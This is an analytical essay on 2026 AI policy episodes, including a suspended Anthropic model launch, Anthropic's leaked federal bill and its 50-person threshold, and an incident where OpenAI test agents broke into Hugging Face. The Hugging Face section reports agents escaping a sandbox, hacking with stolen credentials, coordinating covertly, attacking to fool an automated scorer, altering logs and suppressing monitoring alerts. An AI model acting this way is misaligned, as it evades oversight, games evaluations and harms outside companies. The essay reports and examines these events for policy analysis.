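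The order's ban on licensing covers only what the order authorises, and the government soon used another power. On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched its new model Fable 5 to the public, the government forbade any foreign national to use it or the related model Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from the rest, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards. It said one demonstration of this method had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known.

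The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert. The government never published the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted soon after, so the only detailed account is Anthropic's. The withdrawal after 18 days could mean the evidence was weak, or that Anthropic had dealt with the problem. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that a White House improvising under pressure would overreach. The agencies had not yet built the process the order called for.

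In August officials went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies but declined to publish it (Fortune's *Baffling*, 2026). Most of the industry still didn't know the thresholds or who was on the list of trusted partners. A source told Fortune that only a handful of companies had attended, and smaller developers worried that the rules would entrench those companies (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, pointed out on X that a company can decline to hand over its model but cannot decline the designation. The NSA makes the designation using a test that developers can't see or contest (Breaking Defense, 2026).

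### Briefings, alarm and access

Private briefings prompted the first official responses. Bessent and Powell called in the bankers on the day of the announcement, two days before the meeting became public, and Bessent went on to lead much of the administration's response. Officials in Canada and Britain acted after the news broke, but they mostly added Mythos to the agendas of existing groups.

Public alarm probably helped produce some kind of order. In May Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other conservatives urged the president in a letter to require tests and approval before release. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing. Campaigners' polls call for the same caution as in the SB 1047 fight, but other polls also found majorities worried about AI, and midterm elections were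 five months away. The order nevertheless rules out the compulsory testing that the letter asked for.

The companies had the most influence over the terms. Anthropic and OpenAI had heard the plans early and supported them, while Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg could telephone Trump and change his mind overnight. The largest developers could accept the resulting system without doing much differently. Smaller developers and the public had no comparable access.

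Whether this was a policy distortion depends on what better information would have changed. British tests contradicted the claim that Mythos was mostly hype, and the order doesn't look like the product of a panic, since it imposed no duty on any developer. If the order erred, it did too little. Trump feared the draft would obstruct the industry, although it already made the scheme voluntary and ruled out licensing, so his misunderstanding of the text may have lost the government 60 days of possible early access. Sacks's concern about a future president was reasonable, however, because a president can rewrite an executive order at will. Both men also objected to regulation itself, and firmer evidence about Mythos would probably not have persuaded them to support anything stronger.

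The June directive is a more plausible example of distortion in the other direction. Officials took a commercial product away from all its users over a weakness that, according to Anthropic, exposed only what other public models could also find. They reversed the decision in under three weeks.

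## The Hugging Face break-in and the dismissals at OpenAI, 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, reported that an intruder had got into its systems. It suspected an autonomous AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to work through a task with little supervision. On July 21, three weeks after the Commerce Department withdrew its directive against Anthropic's models, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during one of its tests.

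The break-in produced a large public record within weeks, unlike the unpublished directive against Anthropic. Two of the OpenAI researchers who helped produce that record lost their jobs about five weeks later, for reasons still in dispute.

### The first account

OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure how well several models could hack. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they found a way out, then used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to enter Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" and wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were fixated on the test, a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym, and had gone to Hugging Face to get the solutions.

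Reporters kept the motive but used stronger words for the rest. Kahn and Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the models escaped "in order to cheat on an evaluation". A day later, Fatimah (2026) attributed the phrase "went rogue" to OpenAI in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. The company's post does not contain the word "rogue", and Altman had written on social media of "a significant security incident". The word was still in the headline of CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) in November, though by then in quotation marks.

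Officials acted on this account before any independent investigator had reported. In an August 10 letter to Altman, 29 House Democrats wrote that Congress had to hold hearings and set federal guardrails (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). They wrote mostly of a single "AI agent" but treated its motive as an open question and asked what OpenAI knew.

Some state officials described the incident less carefully. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, announced a joint demand by 15 states and described OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model. The model had broken out of a test, and OpenAI had said in July that it never meant to release it. On August 24, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over what his office called a "massive" data breach in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation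 Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

These errors probably changed little. OpenAI's models had attacked another company for days before OpenAI realised it, and officials had good reason to ask about that even if they had some details wrong.

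### What METR found

OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine how the models had behaved. The two groups published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

About 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI had set them to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

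Their apparent motive was also different. In each ExploitGym problem, a model must break into software and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. Some of the problems were impossible, and agents stuck on those looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right text for any problem, so they didn't need to steal answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the text, and would fail them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the company conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents had done it all "for no improvement on evaluation score".

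The evidence for this motive is the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked, which METR had for about 1,300 runs. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that learning about the scorer was the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack, but that some were looking for solutions to particular problems. OpenAI still called the search for solutions online "a primary driver" in its report. The July account of the motive was therefore more incomplete than false.

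The difference matters for policy. If the models had only been trying to get the answers, a company could prevent a repeat mainly by hiding the answers better. Agents that pool their work and try to alter the records of their actions need much closer monitoring during tests. The August reports also made "rogue" a more accurate description than it had been in July, because OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own problems and were doing whatever might help the group.

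More reassuringly, Greenblatt reported that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. This finding was missing from the letter that Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, sent to Altman on September 9. Citing METR's report, Blumenthal wrote that the agents had coordinated to avoid detection and had even planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys. In Greenblatt's summary, the agents that sacrificed themselves ended their own tests early so that the others could learn how the scorer responded.

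### How long the inquiry took

METR's report came 36 days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for six days in all between July 29 and August 16. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. A report written after the first visit would have contained that mistake and perhaps worse ones.

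By late August the first account had been circulating for five weeks, and the correction did not fully replace it. The day the reports came out, Forlini (2026) explained in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents had not been trying to get the exam's answers. In November Xinhua was still repeating Hugging Face's earlier view that they had been. The Associated Press report by Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, still described one "AI agent".

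### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI decided which dates and questions the inquiry would cover, and excluded its safeguards, the full extent of the damage and its own handling of the incident. The investigators could not run the model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR said the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it.

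METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000 and relied on them to read transcripts too long for three people to get through. It called these AI assistants "often-unreliable". It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

Critics focused on the conditions of the investigation. In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. Another pointed out that OpenAI had at least let the investigators come back for more data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had failed to preserve about 10% of the logs of the agents' activity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told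 the magazine that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

The criticism applies more to METR's omissions than to its findings. OpenAI had little to gain from the new motive, which made its models look more worrying. The questions METR left out were the ones most likely to embarrass the company.

OpenAI said in its own report that one of its teams had noticed agents leaving each other messages in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same activity, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later OpenAI found that its own agents had carried out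 the intrusion.

Blumenthal's letter described nearly 20,000 posts that outside researchers had discovered on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. In September, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reported that incidents at both companies had gone further than either had first disclosed. METR's inquiry corrected the account of one week in July, but by design it could not show how unusual that week was.

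### Three dismissals

Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and was trying to get AI companies to agree to preserve monitorability, the ability to follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

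The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals, and OpenAI said the three employees had mishandled sensitive information. Headlines soon connected the dismissals with the break-in. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) identified all three as staff involved in the Hugging Face investigation, though the article made clear that only two were.

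Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded on October 8 with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked the company to preserve monitorability, set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, and keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators access like that of employees.

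OpenAI replied on X the next morning that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quoted the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

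The three dismissed researchers were more specific. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had permission to use the account for recruiting, and that the IT department had failed to remove her access when she asked. She also said that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni was sharing material with other companies. The three wrote that he removed sensitive details first and understood senior people at OpenAI to support the work. All three denied leaking information about OpenAI's new model, Astra, to *The Information*, which had reported in September that a technique behind it raised security concerns.

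Neither side has published documents that would settle the matter. OpenAI has not quoted the policies or described any violation. The researchers' account is detailed, but it comes only from them. Some of it would be easy to check, since Wang's requests to the IT department should have left a record and METR should have Korbak's messages. For legal reasons, employers often say little about dismissals, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence against it.

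Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, summarised the dispute as being over whether the researchers were punished for being outspoken or for mishandling information. Both could be true. The researchers argued that internal policies were still developing during the investigation and that they had followed the norms of the time. This defence relies on custom, and a company can have a written rule that nobody enforces. If OpenAI had such a rule, it matters whether other people who broke it kept their jobs, and OpenAI has not addressed that.

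When OpenAI's old board dismissed Altman in 2023, it used a vague phrase, gave no examples and let others supply the explanation. The company's new leaders could have learned from this, but in October the phrase "breach of trust" left the reason for the dismissals similarly unclear. Rumours spread, including one that the three people dismissed had shared a memo meant for the board. The three said nobody at the company had ever raised this with them.

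### What the dismissals did to the staff

Wang wrote that the message to remaining OpenAI staff was to expect the same if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. It is hard to test whether staff took it that way, because people who are afraid to speak don't say so. For the same reason, public support from colleagues is a poor measure of private opinion. Forlini described an argument running both on social media and inside the company, which suggests the dismissals had not silenced everyone.

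OpenAI also continued to publish unflattering research. In early October it reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it reported that more capable models were becoming harder to supervise. Approved criticism was therefore still possible. Employees who want to tell an outside evaluator something the company has not approved face a different risk, and Korbak said he lost his job over this kind of contact.

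In late July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them worked at OpenAI, and Wang had coined the term "pacing". Hundreds of OpenAI employees were thus willing to express concern publicly before the dismissals, but we can't tell from their signatures how many would now defend a colleague against the company. In 2023 nearly the whole staff signed a letter against the board, but Microsoft had offered them jobs. The three researchers closed their own letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan that employees had posted that weekend in 2023.

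California's SB 53 might not help someone in Korbak's position. It protects employees responsible for managing the gravest risks if they report a danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, a list that does not include METR.

### California's suit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company deceived the public about its safety practices and became a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In law, a public nuisance is something that interferes with rights the whole community shares. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security.

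The most damaging allegation is that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during testing but had told the public about only 27 of those cases, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. Members of both houses of Congress had asked the company for such information in August and September. Bonta had served a subpoena on September 30, which let him compel answers, a power METR never had. Whether the gap amounts to deception depends on how OpenAI counted the cases and how far its reviews had progressed, and no court has tested the claim yet.

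OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He has a point, since Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement and found three incidents, according to the Office of Representative Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*. Bonta's complaint also relies partly on research that OpenAI chose to publish. A lab that looked less hard for such behaviour, or kept the results to itself, would have given the state less to quote. A lawsuit against the most visible lab may therefore lead the others to disclose less, which is an argument for requiring all labs to report.

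Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, but courts have sometimes counted each person misled as a separate violation. He also wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices and make it surrender profits from them, which probably matter more to a company of its size.

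The public narrative does not appear to have distorted Bonta's suit. He filed it almost four months after the disclosure, and the complaint uses the figure of about 700 agents that METR had established. Neither of his legal claims depends on the agents' motive, the part of the story that had changed.

The remedies legislators proposed vary in how well they fit the facts. In August, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a kill switch, which follows from the image of an AI escaping its cage. But OpenAI began shutting down the tests on July 19, after an alert led it to investigate. Until then, its staff didn't know there was an attack to stop. Blumenthal's demand for mandatory independent audits addresses that failure more directly. In October, the Federal Trade Commission was also developing an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Washington's message to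 AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

### Deadlines for reporting

In July METR had called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). State law already requires some reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

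Neither deadline would have sped up OpenAI's announcement in July, because the company said publicly that its own agents were responsible on July 21, the day after it traced the attack to them. The outcome could have been different if the deadlines had run from the alert of June 27. A 72-hour limit would have expired on June 30, eleven days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and California's 15-day limit on July 12, the day after the break-in. But a deadline that runs from discovery could have done little at that stage, because the staff on call had not recognised the activity as serious.

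California law may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Most of SB 53's definitions of a critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could cite METR's finding that the agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer. The state could answer that the scorer belonged to OpenAI and that the agents had also tried to alter their logs. Whether the company had to report might therefore depend on the agents' motive, which investigators took five weeks to establish.

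In October Anthropic faced criticism over when it disclosed safety incidents in which its models had affected government websites. Amodei did not mention the incidents at a gathering he attended with Trump in late September. The company told officials about them on Thursday, October 8, and published a post on Friday evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi, whose article describes wider impatience in Washington with AI executives. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete, and that it was working with the administration's AI task force on a process for reporting incidents. AI companies have complained that the existing process is unclear.

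The official's complaint and Anthropic's reply can both be accurate. Waiting for a finished review avoids spreading mistakes, but meanwhile an agency may not know that something has happened to its website. How long Anthropic made the agencies wait depends on when it first knew government sites were involved. A fixed deadline would at least have forced the company to record that date.

Short deadlines risk spreading unverified accounts. OpenAI disclosed quickly without one, and its account identified the companies involved correctly but was partly wrong about the motive. If labs had to report dozens of incidents a year within 72 hours, officials would receive many reports before anyone understood the incidents, and a single leak could start a story that took weeks to correct. SB 53 reduces this risk by exempting the reports from the state's public records law, but this also means the reports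 can't be used to correct a false story that is already public. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, which will be too late and too vague to help.

The European Union's NIS2 directive on network security avoids some of this problem by dividing the report into stages. Companies in important sectors must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month after that. A similar rule for AI labs could require them to state quickly which systems their models had reached and explain the motive in the final report. METR's 36 days suggest that a month or so is realistic for a first explanation, if the investigators get the data they ask for. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to tell the agencies within days of finding out that its models had affected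 their websites, but could still have waited until October to explain why.

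## Anthropic's leaked bill and its 50-person threshold, 2026

On October 16, 2026, a week after Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its models had affected government websites, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. The draft would let the government block an AI model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Within days, some coverage was treating 50 as the number of deaths Anthropic considered acceptable.

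The 50-person threshold came from a California law that had caused little anger. It also appeared in the bill that the draft's better-informed critics preferred, and those critics objected mainly to other clauses.

### From the leak to the promised rewrite

Anthropic had published most of the ideas in June as a policy framework. Anthropic wanted governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and to set fines in proportion to a company's worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Amodei wrote in an accompanying essay that Trump's testing order should go further and make tests compulsory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026) says that the company asked Congress to leave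 state AI laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one.

Anthropic says congressional offices then asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that its staff wrote one and gave it to a few of them. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the company confirmed this on the day of the leak. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson defending the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

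AI safety advocates attacked the draft over the weekend. By Monday Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, had replied on X that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Stanciuc (2026) reported on Tuesday, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that Anthropic had told lawmakers it would rewrite that part.

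Amodei returned to the subject in December, in the same X post that gave his account of SB 1047. He said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He described the document as something short of a formal bill. 凤凰网 reports that he also admitted that the document should not have looked like a finished bill and that its clauses overriding state law were too broad.

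That account fits poorly with the spokesperson's statement in October, which called the document "this bill" and said it represented the company's framework. Amodei may well not have read it, but he was campaigning for federal legislation at the time, and his lobbyists were showing Congress a text that he now says went too far.

### What the threshold would do

Under the draft, if an independent evaluator concludes that a new model could soon help somebody release a pathogen that would kill 200 people, the evaluator must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department can then ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model's release or use. The 50-person threshold applies to forecast harm, so the department can do this before anyone has died.

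If the evaluator expected 30 deaths, the department couldn't use this power. Victims could still sue, since the draft left state liability law in place. The government's other options are less clear. Stanciuc reports that the draft barred every other agency and official from suspending a model, whereas Cimino said it did not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. Both accounts could be true if the draft barred only suspensions on grounds of catastrophic risk.

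Few real cases would depend on the difference between 30 deaths and 200, because any forecast for a model able to help make a biological weapon would cover a wide range, and nobody could rule out 50 or more deaths. The word "imminent" would probably decide more cases, because an evaluator can be confident that a model is dangerous without knowing that anybody is about to misuse it. Anthropic's June framework had required only a "significant" risk.

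### The same number in other texts

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, uses the same two figures to define a catastrophic risk, which must also be "foreseeable and material" and arise from a single incident. An earlier version set the number of people at 100, according to a California Assembly analysis, so legislators made the law stricter by lowering it to 50. Anthropic endorsed the bill. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* explained the threshold in one neutral sentence and listed a large trade union among the bill's supporters.

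The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill with the same threshold, was already before Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with two more members from each party. Two days earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, cited the incident as a reason for the bill in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office. The table compares the texts, using the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) for the federal bill.

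| | SB 53 (California) | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Same | Same |
| Kind of risk | Foreseeable and material | The same, and "present or impending" before an emergency order | Foreseeable and imminent |
| Effect of the threshold | Defines what companies must plan for | The same, and limits when the government can stop a model | Limits when the government can stop a model |
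| Who can stop a model | No such power | Commerce secretary, with court review afterwards | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Outside evaluators | Not required | Commerce Department licenses them | They register and certify themselves |

California uses the 50-person threshold to define which dangers a company must prepare for, while Anthropic's draft uses it to limit what the government may do to protect people. That limit is a better reason for anger than the figure itself. But the FRONTIER Act, which critics of the draft presented as the stronger bill, uses the same number to limit the government.

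Who wrote the text, and when, probably explains much of the remaining difference. California's legislators set their threshold in public after debating other versions, while Anthropic, one of the few companies its bill would have restrained, wrote its draft in private. The leak also followed a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests at more than one lab.

### How the claim changed

The early reports were accurate. Bloomberg's account, in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), said the government could block a model if it posed an imminent risk on that scale. TechSpot's headline on Monday had the same facts but replaced "if" with "only if", which described a limit on government power rather than a new power. Which version is fairer depends on what the government could already do, which was in dispute. In June the Commerce Department had used export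 control law to restrict two Anthropic models, which Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called an unprecedented use of those laws.

TechSpot joked below its headline that, apparently, "killing 49 people isn't really a problem". On Tuesday, Tech Times UK published *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), whose headline continued, "Could 50 People Be Put at Risk Before the US Can Stop Dangerous AI?" According to the line below it, critics said the bill let technology firms "dictate acceptable body counts". The body of the article corrected this by explaining that the thresholds concerned anticipated harm.

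A petition on the campaign site Civic Shout went further, calling the bill a "50-Death AI Safety Gamble" in its title. Its organisers began by asking "how many people should have to die" before the government could act, and answered that under Anthropic's proposal it could be more than 50. Two paragraphs later, they conceded that this was "a threshold for predicted harm, not actual deaths".

The message signatories sent to Congress asked lawmakers to preserve state protections, require independent oversight, stop companies from hiding safety information, and let regulators act before a catastrophe. It didn't mention the 50-person threshold that had drawn people in, and its demands were close to those of critics who had read the draft.

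A week after the leak, Neely (2026) gave the clearest correction in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, writing that a threshold for one power to block a release "is not a declaration that smaller harms are acceptable". He still asked whether governments should let a company write the first draft of its own liability test.

### Objections to the rest of the draft

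Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued against the draft without relying on the misreading. He objected mainly to the court petition. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to a judge, separate from anything an evaluator had found, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

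Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could stop a model with a provisional order that took effect as soon as the company received it. The secretary could skip the usual warning if the danger was too imminent to allow it. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, but apart from constitutional claims, no court could review the order until the secretary made it final. After that, a judge could overturn it only on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary.

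Cimino replied that the power to halt a model was substantial and courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the arrangement to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejected the comparison because a mistake with the most capable AI could be permanent. He added that workplace safety officials can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer first.

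Anthropic had reasons to want a judge involved. In the previous eight months, the government had labelled it a supply-chain risk and restricted two of its models, which Hashim thought explained the draft. The FRONTIER Act also offers some protection. The secretary would have to put the basis for an order in writing and could not keep issuing new provisional orders on the same facts. No other official, including the president, could suspend a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so the clause in Anthropic's draft that shut out other agencies was less unusual than it looked.

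Under the leaked bill, anyone could register with the Commerce Department as an evaluator and certify their own competence. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had analysed OpenAI's Pentagon contract, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Several reports stressed that labs could pay their evaluators, but developers would also hire and pay auditors under the FRONTIER Act. Unlike the leaked bill, that Act requires the department to check that an evaluator is independent of the industry and to withdraw its licence if it ignores its own plan or approves models that turn out to be unsafe. The Act also shields licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be thorough.

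Cimino did not directly defend self-certification in his answers on blocking, thresholds and state laws, but he said Anthropic would clarify that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators. States could use that role to supply the rules that the draft left out, though those rules might differ from state to state.

Both bills would override state laws on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic's draft went further and barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. The draft also did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI told Hashim that a law overriding state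 protections should at least create federal rules "that can evolve in time".

Here the draft also conflicted with Anthropic's actions elsewhere. That summer the company had backed AI safety provisions in a Massachusetts bill alongside Encode, while OpenAI objected to them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Cimino said federal law should override state law only with "scalpel-like" precision, and only in return for a stronger national standard. He also said some members of Congress would hesitate to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation.

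Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, although he thought its provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research were better. He found the draft's timing especially bad because the Act predated the summer's incidents, which had made stronger laws politically possible. Safety advocates had not been fully satisfied with the Act either, and in July the advocacy group ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) had called for further changes to it.

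When critics called the draft weak, Cimino said it did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some of Amodei's newer ideas, such as slowing the pace of development, were not ready to be drafted as legal text. Mowshowitz thought this missed the point because a draft that a company gives Congress sets expectations for the negotiation, and legislators would now assume that Anthropic could accept something this weak.

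### Which criticism moved Anthropic

The objection about state laws had the clearest effect. Cimino promised specific new wording only in response to that objection, and Amodei singled out the same clauses in December. He said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, which goes further than Cimino's promise. Cimino offered only more discussion on court petitions.

This was also the easiest objection to concede. Anthropic had argued since June for keeping state laws until Congress passed a rigorous federal one, so critics could cite the company's own position against it. Encode was an ally in Massachusetts, and Anthropic would need the support of such groups for future bills.

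Cimino replied that the draft had taken its threshold language from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". The harshest versions of the misreading could not have prompted his reply, because Tech Times UK published its headline the day after Hashim quoted him. Angry posts over the weekend may have pushed Anthropic to answer. But the company would probably have made the promised rewrite even if everyone had understood the number, because it addressed a real fault in the draft. By that test, the misreading did not distort Anthropic's decision.

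### What legislators heard

Few members of Congress commented publicly, so their reactions are harder to judge. In *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, a newsletter summary of Politico's report, BagheeraAltered (2026) says that the question of overriding state laws was already dividing Democrats on Capitol Hill. After the leak, opponents of state regulation could point out that even Anthropic had proposed overriding it, and supporters that Anthropic had then backed down. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, was among the draft's critics.

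Other bills were also further along. In September, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) had reported that, according to sources, a proposal by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance before 2027. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Anthropic's draft could influence those negotiations without anyone introducing it, so its critics wanted the company to withdraw its concessions quickly.

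The misreading probably brought the draft to people who would otherwise never have read about judicial deference or the licensing of auditors, and some of them signed a petition with sensible demands. But it also drew attention to the provision that Anthropic could defend most easily. Cimino traced the number to California law in one sentence, but he had no comparable answer on self-certified evaluators. Even if Anthropic had halved the threshold to 25 people, the department would still have needed a judge's permission and the evaluators would still have certified themselves.

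There is a sound argument for a lower threshold. Mowshowitz called the existing thresholds a compromise between people worried about AI and an industry that wanted them higher, and said that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had changed the balance of power. That argument applies equally to SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Someone who tells a congressional office that a 50-person threshold is an outrage also gives it a reason to oppose the stronger bill.

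## Warnings of catastrophe and the charge of crying wolf, 2026

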